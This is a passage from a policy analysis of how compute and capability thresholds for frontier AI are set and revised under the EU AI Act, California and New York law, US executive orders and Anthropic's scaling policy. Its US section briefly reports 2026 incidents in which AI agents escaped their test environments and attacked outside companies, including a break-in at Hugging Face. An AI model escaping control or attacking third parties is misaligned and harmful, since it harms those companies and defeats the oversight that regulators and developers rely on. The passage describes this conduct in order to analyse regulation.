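Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the seven criteria. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of the training. The next two are the kinds of input and output the model handles and its performance on benchmarks, including how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The last two are its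 reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. The Annex presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Recital 111 of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, and no formula combines them. A popular model of middling ability could therefore qualify, as could an obscure but very capable one. This flexibility helps designation cover models that nobody anticipated, but makes it rather hard for developers to predict. The Commission can also amend the criteria by delegated act.

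The European Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The alert must include the panel's reasons and the relevant facts. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to agree, which means 31 of the present 60.

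An alert from the panel allows the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to investigate after informing a board of member states, but it does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. The panel cannot use an alert to force a review of the threshold itself, because an alert is about a particular model. The Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, does not mention any alert.

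The developer's duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

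A second kind of designation applies when a developer should have notified the Commission of a model but did not. The developer's duties then date from when the model first met the condition, so failing to notify brings no legal advantage.

Designating individual models works well for a handful of exceptions. If better algorithms produced thirty models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that rivalled the most capable ones, the Commission would need thirty decisions, each open to requests for reassessment. Changing the general test would then make more sense.

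### Rebuttal above the threshold

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the compute before the main training run begins and report the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25.

With the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. Benchmark results can support this claim, as can forecasts based on smaller runs if training has not finished. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

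A developer cannot rely on its safeguards to show that its model poses no systemic risks. In the Commission's view, a highly capable model poses such risks even with good safeguards, and the safeguards are part of how the developer meets its duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.

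If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments against the classification, the heavier duties end when it tells the developer. The developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much more capable. The Commission can also reverse its decision, or designate the model later under Annex XIII.

Rebuttal should get easier as the frontier advances, even if the threshold stays the same. A model trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about as much compute as GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. That is now about a twentieth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, so the developer could reasonably argue that its model is far from the most advanced. But the Act treats rebuttal as exceptional. If most models above the threshold no longer belonged in the category, the Commission would be using a procedure meant for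 exceptions to correct an outdated rule, and every developer would have the full duties in the meantime.

The procedure also does little for older models. Article 52 lets a developer argue against classification when it notifies the Commission, and under the guidelines the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at that time. A developer can request reassessment after six months only if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII. So a developer that notified the Commission of a leading model in 2025 has no express procedure for removing it from the category in 2027, when dozens of better models may exist. Raising the threshold could remove all such models at once.

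Even then, the threshold mostly determines who has to prove whether a model is among the most advanced. The developer of a model above the compute threshold must show that it is not. A model below the threshold that matches the most advanced models still meets the Act's definition. But under the guidelines, until a delegated act adds other tests, a developer has to notify the Commission only if its model exceeds the threshold or comes from a large enough modification of a model already in the category. The Commission would have to find any other model itself and show that it meets the definition. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would shift that work from developers to the AI Office for every model in between.

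### From 10^22 to 10^23 in three months

The Commission can move much faster when a number appears only in its own guidelines. One such number is the threshold for the Act's lower tier, which covers all general-purpose AI models. In April 2025 the Commission consulted on an indicative figure of 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines, dated 18 July, raised it tenfold, to 10^23, less than three months after the consultation opened.

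The Commission explains that several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that universities and research non-profits had built those models purely for research. It decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Commission changed the threshold because it had reconsidered whom to regulate, not because it had discovered that models become general at a higher level of compute.

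The new threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the rule of thumb for training compute, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and would have reached the earlier threshold of 10^22 after 1.7 trillion. The guidelines also require that the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They allow exceptions, so a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the tier if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold can also be included if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

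The Commission can revise its guidelines quickly because they bind nobody outside the Commission. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Developers would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission cannot raise 10^25 in the same way, because Parliament and the Council wrote that figure into the Act. But it has some influence over what counts toward the figure, because its guidelines include an annex on how to estimate training compute. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on operations that clearly count and another 2 × 10^24 on disputed ones, the Commission's decision on the disputed operations would determine whether the model was above the threshold. Excluding them would have much the same effect as raising the threshold slightly, but without an objection period.

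### The one-third rule

The guidelines also set out, at least provisionally, when a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. It does so if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

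If the original model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP normally remains a user of it, but a firm that uses 4 × 10^24 becomes the provider of a new model. Since the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The firm's documentation duties cover only the modification.

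If a firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which produces some odd results.

| Original model (FLOP) | If the firm knows the original compute | If it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^24 (no systemic risk) | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

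For the largest model in the table, the threshold is fifty times lower for a customer who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the model. At the chip price used earlier, it falls from a modification costing about $210 million to one costing about $4 million. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore subject its customers to legal duties they would otherwise avoid.

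The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and another firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so the second firm is not a provider under the indicative test. If the original developer had done the same extra training itself, it would have passed the threshold and had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, or designate the resulting model. It admits that few modifications currently pass the one-third test and calls the rule forward-looking.

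The guidelines are stricter about what a developer does with its own model. They count later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run. They also mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model ends. On a natural reading, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^24 cannot claim that the small one is a separate, exempt model. American state law has no equivalent rule. If a different company does the distilling, its 5 × 10^24 FLOP is far below a third of the original compute, so the European rule probably doesn't cover the small model either.

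### The Joint Research Centre's studies

The Commission could draw on some preparatory work if it wants a test that depends less on compute. In October 2025 it announced six studies by outside researchers for its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (European Commission, 2025). The studies carry a disclaimer that they may not reflect the Commission's position.

The most useful one for revising Article 51, a report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmark scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so one or two numbers can capture most of the differences between them. A standard statistical method, principal components analysis, finds the weights for such a number:

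capability = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + …

A regulator could calculate this for every leading model and draw a line some distance below the top score. Suppose the best model scored 100 and the line was at 90. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that scored 93 would be in the category, and one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that scored 60 would not. The line would rise as the leading models improved, as the Act's definition requires, and nobody would have to estimate compute. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, this measure would have the faults of its benchmarks and could miss a model with one unusually dangerous skill.

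*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* addresses that last problem with a dual trigger that combines a capability test with safety benchmarks. It describes safety benchmarks as still in development, so the second part of the trigger probably won't be usable soon.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine how to measure the reach criterion in Annex XIII. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A biased model that hundreds of millions of people use can do widespread harm even if it is years behind the frontier. Raising or lowering the compute threshold of 10^25 would not identify such a model.

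The remaining studies address how to measure models and when to classify them as general-purpose or new. One volume of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* compares estimates of training compute based on the hardware used with estimates based on the model's parameters, and discusses how to verify declared training runs and detect undeclared ones. *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation* would replace the 10^23 threshold with measured ability in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* suggests comparing a model's answers before and after a modification, or using a proxy such as fine-tuning compute. The one-third rule uses a compute proxy, which takes less work than comparing answers but doesn't show how the modification changed the model.

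### The dispute over 10^25

Almost everyone who has spoken publicly about the European threshold thinks it needs revising. The Commission said in its early questions and answers that it might update the threshold so that the number "continues to single out the most advanced models", and its spokesperson said after DeepSeek's rise that the threshold should change over time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about an update.

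France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the scientific panel, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a clearer or more usable one. The burden on companies is a legitimate reason to reduce compliance costs, but it is not evidence about which models are the most advanced, the question a delegated act has to answer under the wording of Article 51.

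The briefing had led to no public commitment by April 2026, when Bertuzzi described a tension between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable. The Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, could have changed the threshold by ordinary legislation. The Commission had preferred to keep the two matters separate, and Article 51 did not change. The AI Office then began formal supervision under the existing threshold, sending its first requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

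In late November 2026 the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25, and press coverage gave no sign of a draft delegated act. The online text is only weak evidence that no change was under way, because it reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July. It would not show an act that the Commission had adopted since then and that Parliament and the Council were still examining.

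Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American state laws and sharply reduce the number of models covered. But if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 probably used less than 10^26 too, so the higher threshold would not have triggered the presumption for GPT-5 even when it was OpenAI's best model. The Commission would have had to designate it as an exception, and a category for the most advanced models shouldn't depend on that.

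A better delegated act would raise the compute threshold and add a benchmark test. A model that met either one would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Developers of large but mediocre models would no longer have to rebut that presumption, and a model like GPT-5 would qualify on its scores. The Commission's power under Article 51(3) to supplement benchmarks and indicators seems broad enough to allow this. The Commission would still have to choose the benchmarks, decide how close a model's scores must be to those of the leading models, and keep both the benchmarks and that standard up to date. The difficulty of doing so may be part of the reason it has not acted, although it has not said so.

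## How can the United States and its states change theirs?

California must pass a new law to change its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends changes, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. The federal government has no frontier AI statute to amend, but in June 2026 it issued an executive order with a secret threshold and a separate order that shut down one company's models for nineteen days.

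### California's yearly review

An early draft of SB 53, the bill that became California's law, would have allowed faster changes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The committee's analysis of the nearly final bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of this power among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. There was a reasonable case for removing it, because the Attorney General would have both decided which companies had duties and sued them for breaches. But legislators could have given the power to another agency, as the final version of SB 1047 did. Instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Legislature must adopt any update.

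The California Legislature knew that its definition might eventually miss dangerous models. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

For its first review, the California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form that asked about each of the three frontier definitions. It said it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026. None of the responses appears to be public yet. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists a due date of 1 January 2027 and showed no filing as of August 2026. There was no public sign of the report by late November.

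Comments closed before some of the year's most relevant events, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the September release of GPT-6 Astra. The department can still consider these events, because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence, but outsiders could not comment on them through the form.

The Legislature adds to the delay. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. If a bill based on the department's first report followed the same calendar, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, nineteen months after the comments closed. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost sixfold in that time. A department that wants to track a fixed level of danger should therefore recommend a threshold for 2028, not one that fits the models of early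 2026.

### A definition that moved faster

California reacted much faster when events exposed a problem with a different definition. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. Legislators had narrowed several categories in this way while the bill was in the Assembly. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside companies, but these incidents did not fit the law's main categories because nobody died.

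On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists a definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control among the order's items. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the recommendations were due by 16 November, in time for a possible special session of the Legislature. The state published them on 18 November.

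The yearly review matters more for "frontier model" than for "critical safety incident", even though it is slower. A compute threshold can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody has to test or report on the models below it, whereas a widely reported attack makes a gap in an incident definition obvious.

The November recommendations would make the frontier definitions matter more, but do not appear to change them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. CalMatters also lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, down from 15 days, and a duty to disclose how much computing power a developer uses to automate AI research.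 Neither list includes a new definition of "frontier model" or "large frontier developer".

The bills' drafters will have to decide which companies the new duties cover. The governor's summary refers to standards for "all AI companies", while CalMatters says the duty to demonstrate a working shutdown would apply to developers of large AI systems. If the drafters reuse the present definitions, a developer with a dangerous model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from audits and shutdown tests as well as from publishing a report. Errors in the definitions would then do more harm than they do now, because a dangerous model left out would escape more safeguards and a harmless one included would have to undergo expensive independent testing.

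Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, so a bill with heavier duties could appear before the department's report on whom the law should cover. *Trust but Verify* counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. It would make sense to settle the definitions and the new duties in the same bill.

### New York and Illinois

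New York changed its definition in about three months, before the law took effect. When signing a bill, its governor can negotiate changes with the legislature, which then passes them as a "chapter amendment". Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They replaced the spending tests with California's revenue test and dropped the clause on distilled models.

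The distillation clause had covered models that cost more than $5 million in computing to make. At the chip price used earlier, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, so New York would have covered distilled models at one twenty-fifth of its ordinary threshold. The amendment brought the state into line with California, but no known study had found that distilled models of this size were harmless. New York's experience shows that a legislature can revise a definition quickly when the governor wants it to, but the revision was not based on evidence.

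Illinois then adopted matching text in SB 315. The Reason Foundation argues for keeping state definitions aligned, because a developer would struggle to comply with five or ten different ones. But identical definitions are harder to revise, since each statute contains its own copy of the compute threshold. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 would have a frontier model in California but not in New York or Illinois.

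A developer could manage that kind of difference fairly easily by applying the strictest threshold everywhere. It would be harder if California switched to a capability test while Illinois adopted a weighted count of compute, because the developer would need two sets of measurements. States therefore have a stronger reason to act together when they change the metric than when they change only the number. California can also have a large effect by acting alone, because some of the largest AI companies are based there.

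### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

If Congress passed a frontier AI law, it could write the definition itself or let a federal agency write it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests doing both, by putting a general definition in the statute and telling an agency to supply and update the details. A definition in a statute is harder to challenge in court, but an agency has more technical staff and can change its rules more easily than Congress can amend a law.

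Agency rules still take time. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, generally requires an agency to go through a process called notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes its proposed change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. It gives the public time to comment.
3. It responds to the comments and publishes a final rule.
4. It waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.

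The first three steps can take from several months to several years. If the rule is economically significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews its costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. If the whole process took eighteen months and efficiency tripled every year, a threshold that matched a particular danger when the agency proposed it would be about five times too high when it took effect.

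An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause" if following them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security used this exception to waive the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. The exception suits an emergency, such as the discovery that a model below the threshold can help build a biological weapon. It suits routine updates poorly, because a court could reasonably ask why an agency that knew efficiency was improving had not started earlier.

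Congress can shorten the process in the statute itself by setting a deadline for the final rule, limiting the comment period for changes to the number, or exempting those changes from White House review. A short comment period would be easier to justify for a change to the number than for a new metric, which could cover companies that never expected it.

The president can act faster by executive order, but an order cannot create duties for private companies unless an existing statute gives the president that power. President Biden's 2023 order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The next president can also revoke an order immediately, as President Trump did with Biden's on 20 January 2025. That revocation removed the federal definition of a dual-use foundation model without any finding that the threshold was wrong.

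### What the small electric motor case means for AI

Companies can challenge a federal agency's definition in court, and since 2024 they have had a better chance of winning. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means and follow the agency's reading only if they find it persuasive.

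*Legal Considerations* explains the difference with a dispute about small electric motors. A federal energy law defined the term but left some cases unclear. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule defining small motors as those with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a federal court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

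Today the court would compare the two readings and choose the better one. The department would also be in a weaker position because the statute told it to set efficiency standards and tests for small motors but did not explicitly tell it to define small motors. Under Chevron, courts assumed Congress had left such gaps for the agency to fill, but they now assume this less often.

An AI agency could run into the same problem. Suppose Congress copies the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but does not authorise any agency to convert that standard into a number. In 2028 an agency announces that 1.2 × 10^24 operations are enough to meet the standard, because it estimates that efficiency has tripled every year. A developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations. If efficiency had improved by a factor of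 only 1.8 a year, the equivalent figure would be 9.5 × 10^24, well above what the developer used.

The developer could argue that the statute asks what each developer could reasonably expect of its own model, so the agency had no power to set one number for everyone. The agency would reply that Congress must have intended someone to do the calculation. After *Loper Bright*, the court would not have to accept that reply just because it was reasonable. (Courts still give agencies considerable room on questions of fact, so the agency's estimate of the efficiency rate might be safer than its claim to have the power.)

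Congress can avoid this dispute by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term. However, a power to update "the quantity of computing power" would let the agency change 10^26 to 10^25, but probably not add a capability test.

### How much power Congress can hand over

A very broad authorisation creates other risks, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 2022.

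*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical federal law that requires a licence for frontier models and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security update the "technical conditions" that define them. In this scenario, the bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, until developers find a way to train leading models with very little compute. The bureau then adds a capability test to cover those models. A court suspicious of regulation might rule that Congress had never clearly approved such a large extension of the licensing system. The same change would be less vulnerable to such a ruling if the law required only short reports, because its consequences would be smaller.

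The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can delegate to an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, which is normally easy to do. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the existing test. Even under that test, Congress has to give more guidance when an agency's decision could affect the whole economy.

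Congress could address all three doctrines with one clause directing the Secretary of Commerce to define "frontier model" and update the definition every year. The clause would let the Secretary use training compute, measured capability or both, and would require the definition to cover models that could materially contribute to harms listed in the statute. Explicit power to define the term addresses *Loper Bright*. Naming both metrics makes it harder to claim that Congress never considered a capability test, and the list of harms gives the agency a principle to follow. A company could still sue, but it would have fewer arguments.

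These limits apply to federal agencies. If California gave a state agency power over its definitions, state courts would apply their own rules about delegation.

### Two federal models from June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. As part of that process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then determines the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

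Developers who take part can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval. Nevertheless, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considers the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

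This kind of definition can follow capability closely. If a small distilled model became good at finding software flaws, the NSA could designate it without calculating its training compute. The agency could also replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress, and presumably without notice and comment, because the framework is voluntary. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

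The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It warns that the framework could miss important models if developers decline to take part or if the government chooses narrow criteria.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released the discussion draft two days after Trump signed the order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft defines the same three terms as California's law. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, adds a revenue test even for an ordinary "frontier developer". A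 company with a very large model but little revenue has light duties in California and could therefore have none under the federal draft.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What decides coverage | A classified test of cyber capabilities | More than 10^26 operations, plus the developer's revenue |
| Can a developer work out its own status? | No, it has to ask the government | Yes, from its own records |
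| Are the duties binding? | No | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Who can change the threshold | The NSA director, without announcing it | Congress, unless the final text gives an agency that power |
| Effect on state laws | None stated | Blocks state laws on AI model development for three years |

The last row could matter most to the states. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold over those three years. To the extent that the federal act had displaced their laws, states could not respond by lowering their own thresholds. The federal number could still influence California after the three years ended, because the department has a duty to align with it.

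DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a uniform national standard among the sponsors' main reasons for writing the draft. A House Democratic commission on AI criticised the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). A uniform definition is easier for companies to follow, but any error in it applies in every state. A national law that blocks state revisions therefore needs a way to update its own threshold.

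### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the government also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its leading models. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that Anthropic's customers had no warning. The Congressional Research Service describes the target as a frontier model that showed advanced cyber capabilities.

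The government had published neither criteria for deciding which models it might shut down nor a process for a company to get its models back. Universities, hospitals and banks that relied on Claude could not have predicted the order from any statute. A rival developer could not tell whether its next model would be shut down too.

The European Commission can also single out a model below its compute threshold, but it must consider published criteria, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The American action was much faster, which could be valuable if a model posed an immediate danger. But nobody outside the government knew the standard, so outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic's models or a competitor's met it.

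The shutdown also makes Executive Order 14409 look less voluntary. A developer may reasonably prefer a 30-day review to the risk of an order that takes its product off the market. De Mooy suspects laboratories have been cooperating because resisting would be worse for them.

### What can stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep parts of a frontier AI test classified. If the NSA published its questions, developers could train models on them, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack worry the United States most. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could also tune its model to score just below a published threshold. De Mooy accepts that pre-release security reviews are reasonable and that some technical details should stay secret.

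She objects to secrecy about the criteria. The White House said it would not publish the framework, and the administration had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. Developers therefore cannot plan for a review or argue effectively against a designation. Independent researchers also cannot show that a classified threshold misses a dangerous model, as they can with a public threshold such as 10^26 operations.

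De Mooy points to older export controls as a compromise. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could likewise publish a compute or capability screen that tells developers whether to expect a review, then use classified tests to decide the outcome.

This works more easily for compute than for capability. A developer can tell from a threshold of "more than 10^25 operations" whether its model will be reviewed, but it learns almost nothing from "more than 70% on a classified test." The government could make a capability threshold more useful by describing the tasks in general terms and releasing practice questions of similar difficulty. For example, a model might qualify if it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help. The order's offer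 to assess models during development also helps, but only developers willing to deal with the government can use it.

Secret criteria would be easier to oversee if the government published basic statistics. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If, for example, the NSA designated nine of twelve models one year and two of fifteen the next, Congress would have reason to ask whether someone had raised the threshold, even without knowing what it was.

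### What the next Congress might pass

Anthropic has proposed its own definition. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company shared privately with members of Congress and that follows a framework it published in June. The draft would cover developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded company with few sales, which the revenue test in state law exempts.

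The draft would also prevent a repeat of the June shutdown. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would have much more protection than they have against an export-control order, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in this part of the bill.

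The technology investor David Sacks objected to the draft's compute threshold and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American standard. A training run of that size costs about $12.5 million at the price used earlier, so many startups could exceed the threshold. But if the bill keeps the company test from Anthropic's framework, a startup would remain exempt until it had very large AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget. Sacks's warning is much stronger if negotiators drop that test.

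Any federal definition has to get through a divided government. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House after the November 2026 elections. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes a bill usually needs to proceed. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but he expects a veto to be very hard to override unless supporters greatly weaken the bill or attach parts of it to legislation that Congress has to pass.

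## Who revises the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves?

AI companies can revise their own safety thresholds without a vote by any legislature. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. These frameworks were voluntary at first. California now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds and so decide when a model counts as dangerous.

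### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table paraphrases them from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | CB-1: known kinds of weapon | CB-2: new kinds of weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
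| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom they would otherwise have to recruit |
| Possible harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

CB-2 compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose each new generation of models raises the team's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a gain of 25 points counts as crossing the threshold. The third generation after 2023 would cross it, but no model ever would if each were compared only with the generation before it.

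Neither threshold includes a test score, so Anthropic's staff have to judge when a model has crossed one. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that this had been harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had already adopted the stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

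### The pledge Anthropic dropped

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original policy of September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

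Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic said the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the later safeguards alone. (The research organisation RAND had described its own strictest standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible".) Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

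The policy now requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

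Anthropic dropped the pledge because of what competitors and governments were doing. Only the first of its three reasons is a finding about measurement, and that finding doesn't explain the decision. A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold could just as well treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did with biology.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for accelerating AI research far more often than its other thresholds. AI that speeds up this research could bring every other danger sooner.

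| Date | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
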